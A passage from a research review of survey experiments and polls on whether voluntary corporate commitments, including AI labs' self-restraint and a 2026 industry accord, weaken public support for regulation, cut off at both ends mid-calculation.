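which is above the midpoint of 50, so the supporters of regulation have the upper hand. Deep action by the whole industry reduces the total to about 40, and shallow action to about 43. Action by half the industry leaves it at about 52, and the supporters still win.

Malhotra reported that, across the full range of power balances, supporters of regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent when all companies took shallow action, and 4 percent when all took deep action. Action by only part of the industry lowered the 68 percent figure slightly. Malhotra concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", since companies that act together can get most of the political benefit while doing little.

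These percentages count conceivable balances of power and aren't estimates of how often a law would pass. Real balances of power are not equally likely, and companies that oppose a law also lobby. The percentages also depend heavily on average support in these experiments being close to 50. If every group had started at 75 and fallen by 20 points, all of them would still have been above 50, and supporters of regulation would have won under every balance of power. The same loss of support would therefore have much less political effect on an issue where the public strongly favors regulation at the outset.

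### Only credible promises worked in Switzerland

The American scenarios specified that companies would keep their commitments. Real commitments are less certain, and an experiment in Switzerland suggests that this difference matters.

*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2020) reports a survey experiment run before Swiss citizens were due to vote on the Responsible Business Initiative, a proposal to hold companies based in Switzerland liable for harm they caused to people or the environment abroad. In a nationally representative sample of 1,564 people, about 60 percent initially supported state intervention. Voluntary action by companies lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

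*What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that 60 percent of respondents said they would vote for the initiative. The predicted share fell to between 50 and 55 percent in a hypothetical scenario in which companies took strong voluntary measures. This drop of 5 to 10 points is modest, and smaller than the American activists' reaction, but it would have turned a comfortable majority into a close vote.

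NRP 73's *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, a summary of the Swiss research program behind this work, gives two conditions for such an effect. Companies must commit to external audits, and they must keep cooperating across sectors. The second condition resembles breadth. The first was absent from the American experiments, where participants had no reason to wonder whether companies were cheating.

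External audits may therefore make a voluntary effort more likely to work, but also make people more willing to go without a law. The Swiss evidence suggests that the September 2026 AI accord, which has an external auditor, is more capable of weakening demand for regulation than an unaudited promise to behave well. It is unclear whether people have heard of the auditor or believe it will be independent.

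Agreement with the initiative also dropped when respondents saw arguments against it, according to NRP 73's *The attitude of the Swiss population to the issue of corporate responsibility abroad* (2019). Some of the 60 percent evidently held their view loosely, and such people may reconsider for almost any reason. This makes it harder to tell how much of the effect of voluntary action comes from the action itself and how much from its being another argument against the initiative.

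### Household savings and gentle nudges

Other experiments have found similar effects when the voluntary or less demanding measure did not come from a company. They provide more evidence about why substitution happens.

Werfel (2017), in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy when sufficient progress is perceived*, surveyed more than 14,000 people in Japan, where many households had cut their electricity use after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Werfel randomly chose some of them to report what they had done to save energy. Those people were then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had taken more steps to save energy.

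Thinking about their own efforts made some people in this experiment less interested in a government measure, although no participant learned anything new about climate change or the tax. Werfel's evidence suggested that they had come to see individual action as more important relative to regulation. This matches the channel in which voluntary effort makes a law seem less necessary, and it doesn't require anyone to trust a company.

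Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, studied a green-energy nudge that enrolls households in a renewable electricity plan by default and lets them opt out. Across six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, introducing the nudge reduced support for a carbon tax. The researchers attribute this to the nudge giving people false hope that the problem can be solved cheaply.

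The nudge no longer lowered support for the tax when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, as we would expect if false hope had caused the drop. Participants still supported the nudge as much as before, so they didn't have to reject it to support the tax.

This result helps to explain why the American public reacted so similarly to deep and shallow efforts. People may care how much good a voluntary effort does but be unable to judge that from a description. If so, shallow efforts weaken demand for regulation partly because people haven't been told how little good those efforts do. Malhotra suggested that outside bodies may need to audit what companies do and tell the public the results.

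The comparison with companies is imperfect. A carbon tax costs people money, so they welcome a cheap alternative as a reason to avoid it. Most people would not expect a law requiring AI labs to test their models to cost them much, so they have less to gain from persuading themselves that it is unnecessary.

Legislators may react in the same way as the public. In *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, Druckman and Valdes (2019) report an experiment suggesting that state legislators become less inclined to act when they hear that constituents are pressing a company directly to change its conduct, for example with a boycott. This mechanism differs from self-restraint, since the company may not have conceded anything yet, but the result is consistent with the fall in support among the officials whom Malhotra and colleagues surveyed.

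### Hypothetical scenarios, one sitting, no opponents

Participants in the main American experiments were told to suppose that voluntary action had taken place. The scenarios left out the things that make people doubt a corporate promise, such as the company's record and the chance that it will quietly drop the promise later, so the effects are probably larger than real announcements would produce.

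Kolcava's experiment on greenwashing, with 2,112 Swiss voters in late 2019, used real pledges instead. Some participants read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, while others read about the efforts of either supermarkets or car importers. The supermarkets, for example, promised to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes by the end of 2020, nearly 5 percent of the plastic waste from Swiss households. Reading about the pledges alone did not significantly change support for regulation in either industry. But support fell among people on the political left and people who cared strongly about the environment, which is broadly consistent with the reaction of the American activists. Support rose slightly among people on the right, though not by enough to rule out chance.

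The pledges in that experiment were modest, and plastic waste was already a familiar subject in Switzerland, so the experiment doesn't cleanly compare real with hypothetical action. But it does suggest that an ordinary corporate announcement is unlikely to lower support for regulation by 10 or 20 points.

Everyone in the American studies read about the harm, such as dying bees or overfished tuna, before giving a first answer, so the later fall in support measures the effect of the restraint alone. The results are therefore a better guide to industry-wide commitments on known problems than to decisions to withhold a model, from which the public also learns of a danger.

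Participants also gave all their answers in one sitting, so these results don't show how the effect changes over time. It may fade within days, grow if companies keep repeating the message, or reverse if they break their promises. An industry that wants to forestall a law needs the effect to last while legislators consider the bill.

No one in the American scenarios argued that the voluntary effort was inadequate. In a real dispute, campaigners would criticize a shallow effort, and their criticism might restore support for regulation.

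Kolcava had a third group of participants read the companies' pledges followed by a text, laid out like a magazine article, that accused the companies of greenwashing. This group rated the voluntary measures 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than people who had read the neutral text. But they were hardly more supportive of regulation than people who had read only the pledges. Their support for making companies report on their efforts was 0.16 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and their support for stricter rules did not differ significantly.

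That seems to conflict with the carbon tax experiments, in which a correction restored support. One explanation is that the Swiss pledges had barely reduced average support, so there was little for the accusation to restore. The content of the criticism may also matter. Hagmann and colleagues told people how little the alternative would accomplish and addressed the cost of the tax, whereas the greenwashing article attacked the companies' honesty and made no case for a law. Campaigners who want to counter a voluntary AI code might therefore do better to explain what it leaves undone, and why a law would be affordable, than to accuse the labs of bad faith.

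## Experiments that found no effect or the opposite

Several experiments published since 2019 have found that voluntary action by companies changes support for regulation by only a few points, and sometimes increases it. One team repeated the test in which a whole industry takes part and found almost none of the large drop in support that Malhotra, Monin and Tomz had reported.

### One company at a time

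In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler tested whether hearing that companies have made a change, such as switching to cage-free eggs, makes people more or less willing to require the change by law. In two studies, they found that announced changes could increase support for a law, although the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues, evidently summarizing the same work, describe a moderate increase, particularly among conservatives.

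One possible reason is that people trust some messengers more than others. The American Bar Foundation's description of the project, *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, asks whether a big energy company's customers and shareholders would be more likely to accept that climate change is real if the company publicly recognized it. Someone who distrusts environmental groups might well listen to an oil company on this subject. Dana and Nadler therefore suggest that legislators cite corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

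Kim and colleagues made their tests more realistic by using the companies' own publicity. They ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 people in total, in samples designed to represent the US population. Preregistering means filing the study plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever result looks best afterwards.

The first experiment concerned bottle bills, laws that require shoppers to pay a small deposit on a drink, which they get back when they return the bottle. Only some participants read about the plastic waste pledges that Coca-Cola advertises. Separately, the researchers told some participants that Coca-Cola supported a proposed bottle bill, others that it opposed the bill, and the rest nothing about its position. They could do this without lying because Coca-Cola has supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others.

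This design separates the effect of a company's pledges from the effect of its position on the bill. Suppose that among people who hadn't read the pledges, support for the bill was 4 points higher when they heard that Coca-Cola backed it than when they heard that Coca-Cola opposed it. If the pledges make the company more persuasive, that gap should be wider, perhaps 10 points, among people who had read them.

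People who read the pledges thought Coca-Cola was more moral and more credible. But the pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill, and they didn't make Coca-Cola meaningfully more persuasive in either direction.

If the Coca-Cola result applies to AI, Anthropic's six-week delay may have improved people's opinion of the company without making Amodei's case for a mandate more convincing. But the result might not apply, because Americans have far more reason to defer to a company that seems trustworthy when the subject is advanced AI than when it is a bottle deposit, which most of them can judge for themselves.

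The researchers designed the second experiment to make a change in opinion as likely as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because fewer people have fixed views on them and because the earlier American experiments had found their largest drops in support for regulation on that issue. Participants read about Walmart's efforts in material drawn from its marketing and from Friends of the Earth, an environmental group whose support the researchers included to make the efforts more credible. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, so that nobody would feel awkward opposing it. The researchers then measured support for three laws: a ban on lawn and garden use, a full ban, and a labeling requirement.

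People who had read about Walmart were about 3 points more supportive on a 100-point scale than people who hadn't. When the researchers compared the same people's answers before and after reading, support had risen by about 5 points. Kim and colleagues consider the effect real but too small to matter in practice, because 3 points is roughly a seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers vary.

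The rise may be partly due to Friends of the Earth, because an environmental group that praises a retailer for protecting bees also reminds readers that bees need protecting. The results of the two experiments may also differ less than they appear to, because the first had a smaller sample and could easily have missed an effect of 3 points.

The work appeared in the American Law and Economics Review in 2025 and won the journal's prize for the best empirical paper, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Hajin Kim Receives American Law and Economics Review Best (Empirical) Paper Prize* (2026).

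### How two beliefs can offset each other

To find out why support had risen, Kim and colleagues also measured what participants in the Walmart experiment believed. People who read about the company's efforts thought it less likely to oppose the regulations, which makes a law seem more feasible, and people with this belief tended to support the regulations more. But the readers also thought the insecticide problem was already being fixed, which makes a law seem less necessary, and people with that belief tended to support the regulations less.

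This kind of mediation analysis divides the total effect of a text into parts:

total effect = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + remainder.

- *a*₁ is how much the text changed the belief that Walmart would accept a law, and *b*₁ is how much support differs with each point of that belief.
- *a*₂ and *b*₂ are the same quantities for the belief that the problem is already being fixed.
- The remainder covers every other way in which the text affected support.

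Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text adds 12 points to the belief that Walmart would accept a law, and each point goes with 0.4 points more support, for a gain of 4.8 points. Suppose it also adds 10 points to the belief that the problem is being fixed, and each of those points goes with 0.2 points less support, for a loss of 2 points. The net rise is 2.8 points, close to what the researchers observed, but the total alone would hide the 2-point loss.

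The experiment supports only the *a* terms. The researchers randomly assigned who read about Walmart, but not who held which belief, so *b* is an ordinary correlation. People who already like a law may assume that a sensible company would accept it, in which case their support causes the belief. To test that link, researchers would have to change the belief directly, for instance by telling some of the people who read about Walmart that the company would fight the law anyway. Kim and colleagues say only that the results are consistent with two competing mechanisms.

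If both mechanisms are real, their balance should depend on how a company behaves politically. A lab that restrains itself and publicly asks for a law tells people directly that it would accept one. Substitution seems more likely when a lab signs a safety pledge while lobbying against bills, because people who notice both are reassured that someone is fixing the problem but see no sign that the lab would accept a law.

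### The industry-wide test repeated

Kim and colleagues also repeated the test in which every company in an industry acts. Like the original researchers, they compared each participant's support before and after reading the scenario. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a manipulation check, which tested whether they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a marginally significant drop. In the original experiments, support among the general public had fallen by 10 to 11 points.

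Inattention can't explain much of the gap. If careless readers had masked a 10-point fall, excluding them from the analysis should have revealed most of it.

The original result doesn't look like a fluke either. Malhotra and colleagues found that support for regulation fell in several separate samples, including one in 2018 that read about the same insecticides. The results probably differ because of the participants, the wording or the period.

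One possible explanation for the two teams' different results is news coverage. By the time of the later experiments, corporate social and environmental efforts had become a common news topic. People who already assume that companies are making such efforts may react little when a survey asks them to imagine it. Kim and colleagues thought this plausible enough to check whether their participants already held that belief, but the explanation remains a guess.

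The replication deserves more weight than the original in predicting how the general public would react now, because it is more recent and a separate team ran it. An industry-wide pledge could still cause a 10-point fall, but that no longer looks typical.

### Changed beliefs, unchanged preferences

People can change their opinion of a voluntary effort without changing their support for a law. In Kolcava's Swiss experiment, the accusation of greenwashing lowered the perceived effectiveness of the companies' efforts by about 0.41 standard deviations, nearly three times the size of the Walmart effect. Readers also became less convinced that protecting the environment was in the companies' economic interest, by 0.48 points on the seven-point scale, or 0.24 standard deviations. According to Kolcava's theory, both changes should have raised demand for regulation, but average support barely changed.

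Among people who read about car importers, the accusation lowered the expected cost of regulation to consumers by 0.31 points. This fits the theory, because if importers have done little so far, the cheap improvements are still available. Support for making importers report publicly on their emissions also rose, by 0.24 points compared with the neutral text and 0.27 compared with the pledges alone. Of these two differences, only the second was statistically significant by the usual standard, and because the study measured so many outcomes, it could be due to chance.

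Among people who read about supermarkets, support for a drastic legal cut in disposable products was already higher than the equivalent support for cars, so it had less room to rise. People also held consumers less responsible after reading the pledges alone, by 0.31 points, but more responsible when the accusation followed the pledges, by 0.42 points. Someone who concludes that the supermarkets are bluffing may decide to buy fewer packaged salads rather than demand a law. This resembles Werfel's finding in Japan that people who had thought about their own energy savings became less supportive of a carbon tax.

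Shoppers can avoid plastic, but people can't avoid most of the dangers that AI labs describe, such as cyberattacks, by declining to use a chatbot. People disappointed by a lab's promises might therefore be more likely to demand a law than shoppers disappointed by a supermarket's.

*Green Investing and Political Behavior* (2026) also found no substitution in an experiment with real money, although it tested people's own investments rather than corporate promises. Shortly before a Swiss referendum on a climate law, researchers gave some participants an opportunity to invest in a climate-friendly fund, then measured voting intentions and donations to political causes. The opportunity didn't reduce support for climate regulation, and a repeat in the United Kingdom gave similar results. The estimates rule out a crowding-out effect and suggest a modest rise in support.

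That is harder to reconcile with the experiments on green-energy nudges, in which Hagmann and colleagues blamed false hope for the fall in support for a carbon tax. *Is Sustainable Finance a Dangerous Placebo?* (2023), an earlier version of the investment paper, reports that the 2,051 Swiss participants seemed to overestimate how much good the fund would do, but this false hope didn't reduce their support for the law. The timing may explain this, because in the weeks before a referendum people hear from campaigners on both sides and many have already made up their minds. If so, a voluntary AI commitment should affect opinion less during a public fight over a bill than when few people have heard of the bill.

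### Opposite reactions on the left and right

Kolcava's averages also don't show that people reacted to the pledges in opposite ways, with support for regulation falling on the left and rising slightly on the right. On the left, the accusation of greenwashing did not raise support above the level among people who had read the neutral text. On the right, the accusation raised support further, and the combined rise was statistically significant in some comparisons.

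Kolcava suggests that people on the right may see regulation as a minimum standard that makes other companies catch up once the better ones have voluntarily improved. This would fit both the rise that Dana and Nadler found in the United States and the original American experiments, in which support fell most among activists.

The same pattern could result from how strongly people supported the law at the start, rather than from their ideology. People who already strongly favor or oppose a law have little room to move further in that direction, so anything that made both groups reconsider would bring them closer together. Kolcava assigned the texts at random but couldn't assign people's politics, so the data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

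A company's restraint can change a law's political prospects without changing average support for it. Suppose half of voters lean left and rate their support for a law at 80 out of 100, while the other half lean right and rate theirs at 40. If the company's restraint moves the left to 75 and the right to 45, the average stays at 60 and a pollster reports no effect. It might now be easier to win votes for the law from both parties. Fewer people might also be willing to campaign for it, because its strongest supporters have become less enthusiastic.

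### What people choose when they can have both

Most of these experiments told people about a voluntary effort and then asked them about a law. In *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) instead let 1,941 Swiss citizens choose between different mixtures of the two.

Each participant saw five pairs of policy proposals for reducing either climate-damaging investments or pesticide overuse, and picked one from each pair. All the proposals served a target set by the government. They differed at random in who would decide on the measures, whether companies would report publicly, who would check the reports, and when binding rules would follow if companies missed the target. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one mattered. In the table, NGOs are non-governmental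 organizations, such as environmental groups.

| Feature of the proposal | How often people chose it |
|---|---|
| Firms alone decide | 32% |
| Parliament alone decides | 43% |
| Two of the three decide (firms, parliament, NGOs) | 52–55% |
| Firms, parliament and NGOs decide together | 65% |
| Nobody checks firms' reports | 37% |
| NGOs or the federal administration check them | 50–52% |
| Both check them | 60% |

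People had to pick one proposal from each pair, so the average proposal won half the time. The percentages measure how a proposal fared against the alternatives and don't predict how many people would vote for it.

In a survey from late 2019, people were 13 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal with public reporting than one with confidential reporting. Compared with no threat, the threat of binding rules by 2025 raised a proposal's share by 18 points, while the threat of rules by 2035 raised it by 12 and by 2045 by 5.

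Companies acting alone were the least popular option, but people also preferred a joint process to parliament acting alone. Even those most concerned about the environment preferred the joint process, though they cared more about including NGOs than about including companies.

People were about 5 percentage points less likely to name parliament among those most responsible for a policy's outcome when companies and NGOs designed the policy and parliament only adopted it. Legislators who let an industry help write its own rules may therefore escape a little of the blame if the rules fail.

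People's general view of business and government may affect whether they want a mixture of self-regulation and government intervention. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, surveyed 1,677 Swiss adults about issues that included plastic packaging and cotton clothing. People who thought business and government cooperate were more supportive of self-regulation. Those who thought one obstructs the other tended to favor either self-regulation or government intervention. The survey had no random assignment, so these views may not have caused the preferences.

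Because mixtures are popular, the earlier falls in support may reflect a shift towards them rather than a rejection of binding rules. The American experiments of 2013 to 2016 mostly measured support for government bans. A participant who came to prefer a voluntary scheme with a legal deadline could express this only by giving the ban less support, which made the response indistinguishable from that of someone who no longer wanted binding rules.

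The September 2026 AI accord has an external auditor, one of the features that Swiss participants valued. It sets no deadline after which binding rules take over if the companies fall short. Adding a deadline might make the accord more popular and less of a substitute for law, although the Swiss results concern banks and farms and can't show how Americans would react.

### Why the results differ

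The experiments differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say what produced the different results.

| Experiment | Who acted | Real or hypothetical | Proposed law | Change in public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra and colleagues | All firms in an industry | Hypothetical | Mostly bans | Fell 10–11 points |
| Malhotra and colleagues | Half of firms | Hypothetical | Mostly bans | Fell 2–3 points |
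| Kim and colleagues, first study | Coca-Cola | Real | Bottle deposits | No significant change |
| Kim and colleagues, second study | Walmart | Real | Two bans and a labeling rule | Rose 3–5 points |
| Kim and colleagues, replication | All firms in an industry | Hypothetical | As in the original | No significant change |
| Kolcava, pledges only | Supermarkets or car importers | Real | Mandatory reports and drastic legal cuts | No significant change |

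The number of companies taking part is the best-tested explanation. Malhotra and colleagues varied this number at random and found that it had a large effect. It could also explain why support didn't fall when only Coca-Cola or Walmart acted, but not why support hardly fell in the replication, where all the companies took part. Industry-wide action may therefore be necessary for a large fall but not sufficient. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that participation matters because people see only industry-wide action as a true substitute for law, but this is a conjecture.

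How researchers made their comparisons explains little of why their results differ. Malhotra and colleagues found similar falls whether or not participants had answered the question beforehand. The Walmart experiment found a rise both when it compared the same people before and after and when it compared different people, though the rise was slightly larger with the same people.

It is less clear whether real pledges have weaker effects than hypothetical ones, because none of these experiments presented the same commitment as real to some people and hypothetical to others. The replication also used a hypothetical scenario and still found almost no effect.

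How far the law goes beyond what companies already do could matter more. In the packaging scenario, companies put recycled material in containers that the government was considering banning. Using recycled material doesn't show that a ban would work, and it gives people an appealing compromise. Dana and Nadler, by contrast, asked about laws requiring a practice that companies had already adopted, which showed that compliance was possible. Voluntary action might therefore lower support for a much stricter law but raise support for one that requires the same practice.

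For AI, this would mean that labs' published safety frameworks build support for disclosure laws such as SB 53 but weaken support for a license requirement or a power to block releases. The evidence is mixed. One of the three laws in the Walmart experiment was a full ban, yet support across the three still rose. A direct test would describe the same voluntary effort to everyone and randomly vary the strictness of the law. None of the experiments in the table did that, and none concerned AI.

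The null results also don't rule out an effect on activists, because Kim and colleagues and Kolcava studied the general public. In the original experiments, the largest falls were among activists. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their studies provide little evidence on whether voluntary efforts lead activists to target companies instead of legislatures, or give companies more credibility with the regulators they lobby. In the forestalling model, a law depends on whether someone organizes a campaign for it, and activists are the most likely to do so.

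## Surveys of what the public wants from AI companies and governments

Surveys about AI mostly measure what people think at a given time, whereas the experiments on eggs, insecticides and plastic packaging measured how opinions change. In 2025 and 2026, several pollsters asked whether AI companies should set their own rules or answer to a government. Most Americans preferred the government, but the size of the majority depended heavily on the question, and people in some other countries had no such preference.

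### Voluntary and required rules side by side

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. One question described two ways of checking advanced AI models before release: a voluntary review, in which companies "could choose to let the federal government test" their models, and a required one, in which they would have to submit them for a government safety review. Voters preferred required review by 65 percent to 22 percent, and the rest weren't sure.

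Respondents also chose who should lead on safety standards. Under the company-led option, AI companies would write the standards, follow them and judge for themselves whether they had met them. Under the government-led option, the federal government would write the standards and judge whether companies had met them. Respondents preferred the government-led option by 62 percent to 24 percent.

| Choice | Stricter option | Lighter option | Democrats choosing stricter | Republicans choosing stricter |
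|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |
| Formal review before release, or relying mostly on companies' own tests | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Mandatory guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |

The parties differ little by American standards, and age matters more. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that only 50 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review.

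The AI Policy Institute advocates regulation, and it wrote and ran the June questionnaire itself. Its *New Polling* describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about an urgent need for public policy. In 2023 the institute commissioned the pollster YouGov to repeat some of its questions, and the results were similar. That is reassuring about the institute's sample, but YouGov used the same wording, so we can't tell from the similar results whether the wording favors regulation.

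The June wording was mixed in this respect. Before the question on required review, voters read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, but also that a formal review could create red tape and slow innovation. The company-led option was easy to dislike because it had companies assess their own work. AI Policy Institute's earlier *New Poll* combined even more in one answer. In that poll, 80 percent of voters chose the approach that included mandatory safety measures, certification by a government board and protection against bioweapons.

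These questions also left out the features that made voluntary action most persuasive in the environmental experiments. Voters weren't told how many companies would volunteer for review, and the company-led standards had no outside auditor. The September 2026 accord, with its auditor and six signatories, might have drawn more support against required review than the voluntary scheme did.

Support for a strict rule also depends on what people expect to get without it. When the institute offered voters a choice between a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban, but only 21 percent chose it over mandatory guardrails. A voluntary effort could have a similar effect by making the lack of a law seem more acceptable. But the guardrails were binding rules, and the institute didn't test whether a voluntary code would also draw voters away from the ban.

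The large majorities suggest a limit on what substitution could achieve. If an impressive industry code moved 10 in every 100 voters from favoring required review to favoring voluntary review, required review would still lead by 55 to 32. Support started much closer to an even split in the American environmental experiments.

### Choosing between whole packages

People answering a direct question compare two options on a single point. The Swiss study of mixed regulation instead used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary randomly. A feature affects the result only if people care about it enough to change which package they choose.

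Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals: three on AI in the workplace, three on policing and three on warfare. The proposals varied in three ways:

- The aim was either to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules.
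- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

On average, aiming at safety made a proposal 12.5 percentage points more likely to win than aiming at innovation. Having technology firms develop the rules made it 2.9 points less likely to win than having a government do so.

That second effect is far smaller than the lead for government-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's June poll. This is partly because both proposals named the same rule-maker in about 43 percent of pairs, so the rule-maker couldn't affect the choice in those pairs. In the remaining pairs, the published estimates imply that the government's proposal won roughly 52 or 53 percent of the time. The equivalent figure in the June poll was 72 percent, excluding people who weren't sure.

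The rest of the gap probably comes from the competing features and the more neutral wording. Lundgren and Tallberg didn't tell people that companies would grade themselves. People comparing packages could also give up their preferred rule-maker to get their preferred aim, and many did. Americans in this experiment gave a rule's aim about six times as much weight as who developed it. Based on their choices, they would pick a national safety rule developed by technology firms in an estimated 57 percent of the comparisons that included it, and a national innovation rule developed by the government in an estimated 43 percent.

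Self-restraint by companies could therefore reduce demand for regulation more than the direct polls suggest. Many people may want government rules mainly because they expect those rules to protect them, and might settle for company rules if they believed those would protect them too.

The preference for government also varied by country.

| Country | Change in a proposal's chance of winning if firms develop the rules |
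|---|---|
| China | −10.5 points |
| Germany | −5.7 points |
| United Kingdom | −5.2 points |
| United States | −2.8 points |
| India | −1.6 points (not significant) |
| Brazil | +2.6 points |
| South Africa | +3.0 points (not significant) |

Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation. The estimated preference in South Africa is a little larger but much less certain, because the online sample included few people with little education and the researchers had to give some of them more than 16 times the average weight. India's sample had the same problem. Lundgren and Tallberg connect the openness to private rules in Brazil and South Africa with earlier research finding that people favor alternatives to the state where it is less equipped to govern complex technologies. If that explanation is right, self-restraint by AI labs could weaken demand for regulation more in countries where people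 doubt that their government could govern AI.

Two other details suggest that many people hold this preference loosely. In the workplace questions, people showed no clear preference between firms and government. And the preference for government was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, which implies that it started at only about half a point. The preference was 8.6 points stronger among people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. People with all three are also more likely to have political influence.

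The experiment asked who should *develop* a rule, not whether the rule should be binding. The introduction described the firms' role as "private self-regulation", but some participants may still have imagined rules that companies write and a government enforces.

### Suspicion of companies and limited faith in governments

Many Americans doubt the motives of AI companies even when the companies ask for regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults about the rules the industry had proposed for itself. Forty-three percent thought the proposals were meant mainly to benefit the companies, 9 percent mainly to protect the public, and 15 percent both equally. The remaining 33 percent didn't feel able to judge.

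In the same survey, 89 percent wanted to make companies publish their safety tests, so at least 32 percent both suspected the industry's motives and supported that rule. Evidently, people can want the same thing as a company without trusting it. This fits the bottle-bill experiment, in which a better image didn't make Coca-Cola more persuasive.

Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to decide whether a model was safe, while Anthropic and the US government were publicly fighting over the safety of a new one. Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation. Republicans chose the government over Anthropic by 38 percent to 9, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Democrats also trusted the government more, despite the Trump administration's prominent role in the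 dispute.

A lab's withholding decision can't reassure or alarm people who haven't followed the story, and 56 percent of Americans said they hadn't followed this one closely enough to take a side.

In a much larger survey, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans for Anthropic (2026) in November and December 2025. Only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. But the federal government and international bodies each got only 20 percent. Independent experts did best, with 43 percent.

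Even so, 71 percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, though "involved" is vague and much weaker than a power to block releases. When people picked the three measures they thought would do most to make AI benefit humanity, 47 percent chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44 percent chose putting safety ahead of growth. Anthropic has an interest in both results, because it is one of the companies whose trustworthiness people were judging and it campaigns for mandatory testing. However, the results agree with those of other pollsters.

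If people don't much trust the government, evidence that companies are responsible may do little to change their minds about a law. They may want the law so that someone can punish a company that behaves badly, and self-restraint doesn't give anyone that power.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked a different question and got a less tidy answer. In March and April 2025 they surveyed 2,000 American adults through the research organization RAND. On a ten-point scale, 78 percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or above. The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, and offered six arrangements:

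- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a partnership between government and business
- a partnership of several countries
- no oversight at all

The most popular answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose an arrangement picked one of the two partnerships. This result resembles the Swiss preference for joint rule-making.

Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring lowered their odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above" by about 9 percent, and raised their odds of choosing a partnership of countries by about 23 percent. But the question was about who should *run* powerful AI, and someone might want a company to run it under strict government rules.

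### Whether trust in companies lowers support for regulation

One way restraint could reduce demand for regulation is by making people trust the labs more. This requires that people who trust the labs more also want less regulation, and two studies seem to conflict on whether they do.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to compare people's trust in AI companies with their support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. People whose trust in companies was one standard deviation higher were 0.27 standard deviations less supportive of slowing development and 0.11 less supportive of bans, after controlling for age, politics, trust in government and trust in AI technology.

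Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust AI companies may expect them to adopt safeguards voluntarily, which would make government intervention less necessary. This is the substitution argument, but perceived risk is another explanation for the figures. People who think AI is fairly harmless have less reason to distrust the companies or to want them slowed down. When the researchers also controlled for how risky people thought AI was, the link between trust and support for slowing AI fell by about half, to 0.14, and the link with support for bans was no longer distinguishable from zero.

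The trust measure makes this problem worse. One of its three questions was whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Someone who answers yes is expressing both confidence in the company and a belief that a major danger is under control.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and agreement that "AI requires regulation". People with high trust scored slightly higher than people with low trust, by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale. This positive link was clearer when the researchers looked only at whether a person agreed at all.

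They also controlled for perceived risk, but that can't explain much of the disagreement, because the correlation in their data was only 0.04 before any adjustment. The outcome they measured probably matters more. Someone can think that AI requires regulation without wanting to slow it down, and some of the regulation in their experiment was explicitly meant to strengthen innovation. Fear of AI had a correlation of only 0.11 with agreement that AI requires regulation, whereas in the data of Bullock and colleagues, perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing AI and 0.64 with support for bans.

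Results from Anthropic fit this explanation. About 6 percent of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home. This group trusted AI companies more than other Americans did and was much less likely to say that development should slow or stop. But 74 percent of them wanted the government involved, compared with 71 percent of the public. People who trust the companies seem to object more to restricting AI than to regulating it.

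Trust may also affect whom people want to make the rules. In an exploratory analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high trust in technology companies preferred government over firms less strongly, though they still slightly preferred government.

For withheld models, the 2023 figures suggest that fear matters more than trust. Suppose that a withholding decision raised both trust in AI companies and perceived risk by a fifth of a standard deviation. With both in the calculation, trust has a coefficient of −0.14 and perceived risk one of 0.49, so support for slowing AI would change by

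0.2 × (−0.14) + 0.2 × 0.49 = +0.07 standard deviations,

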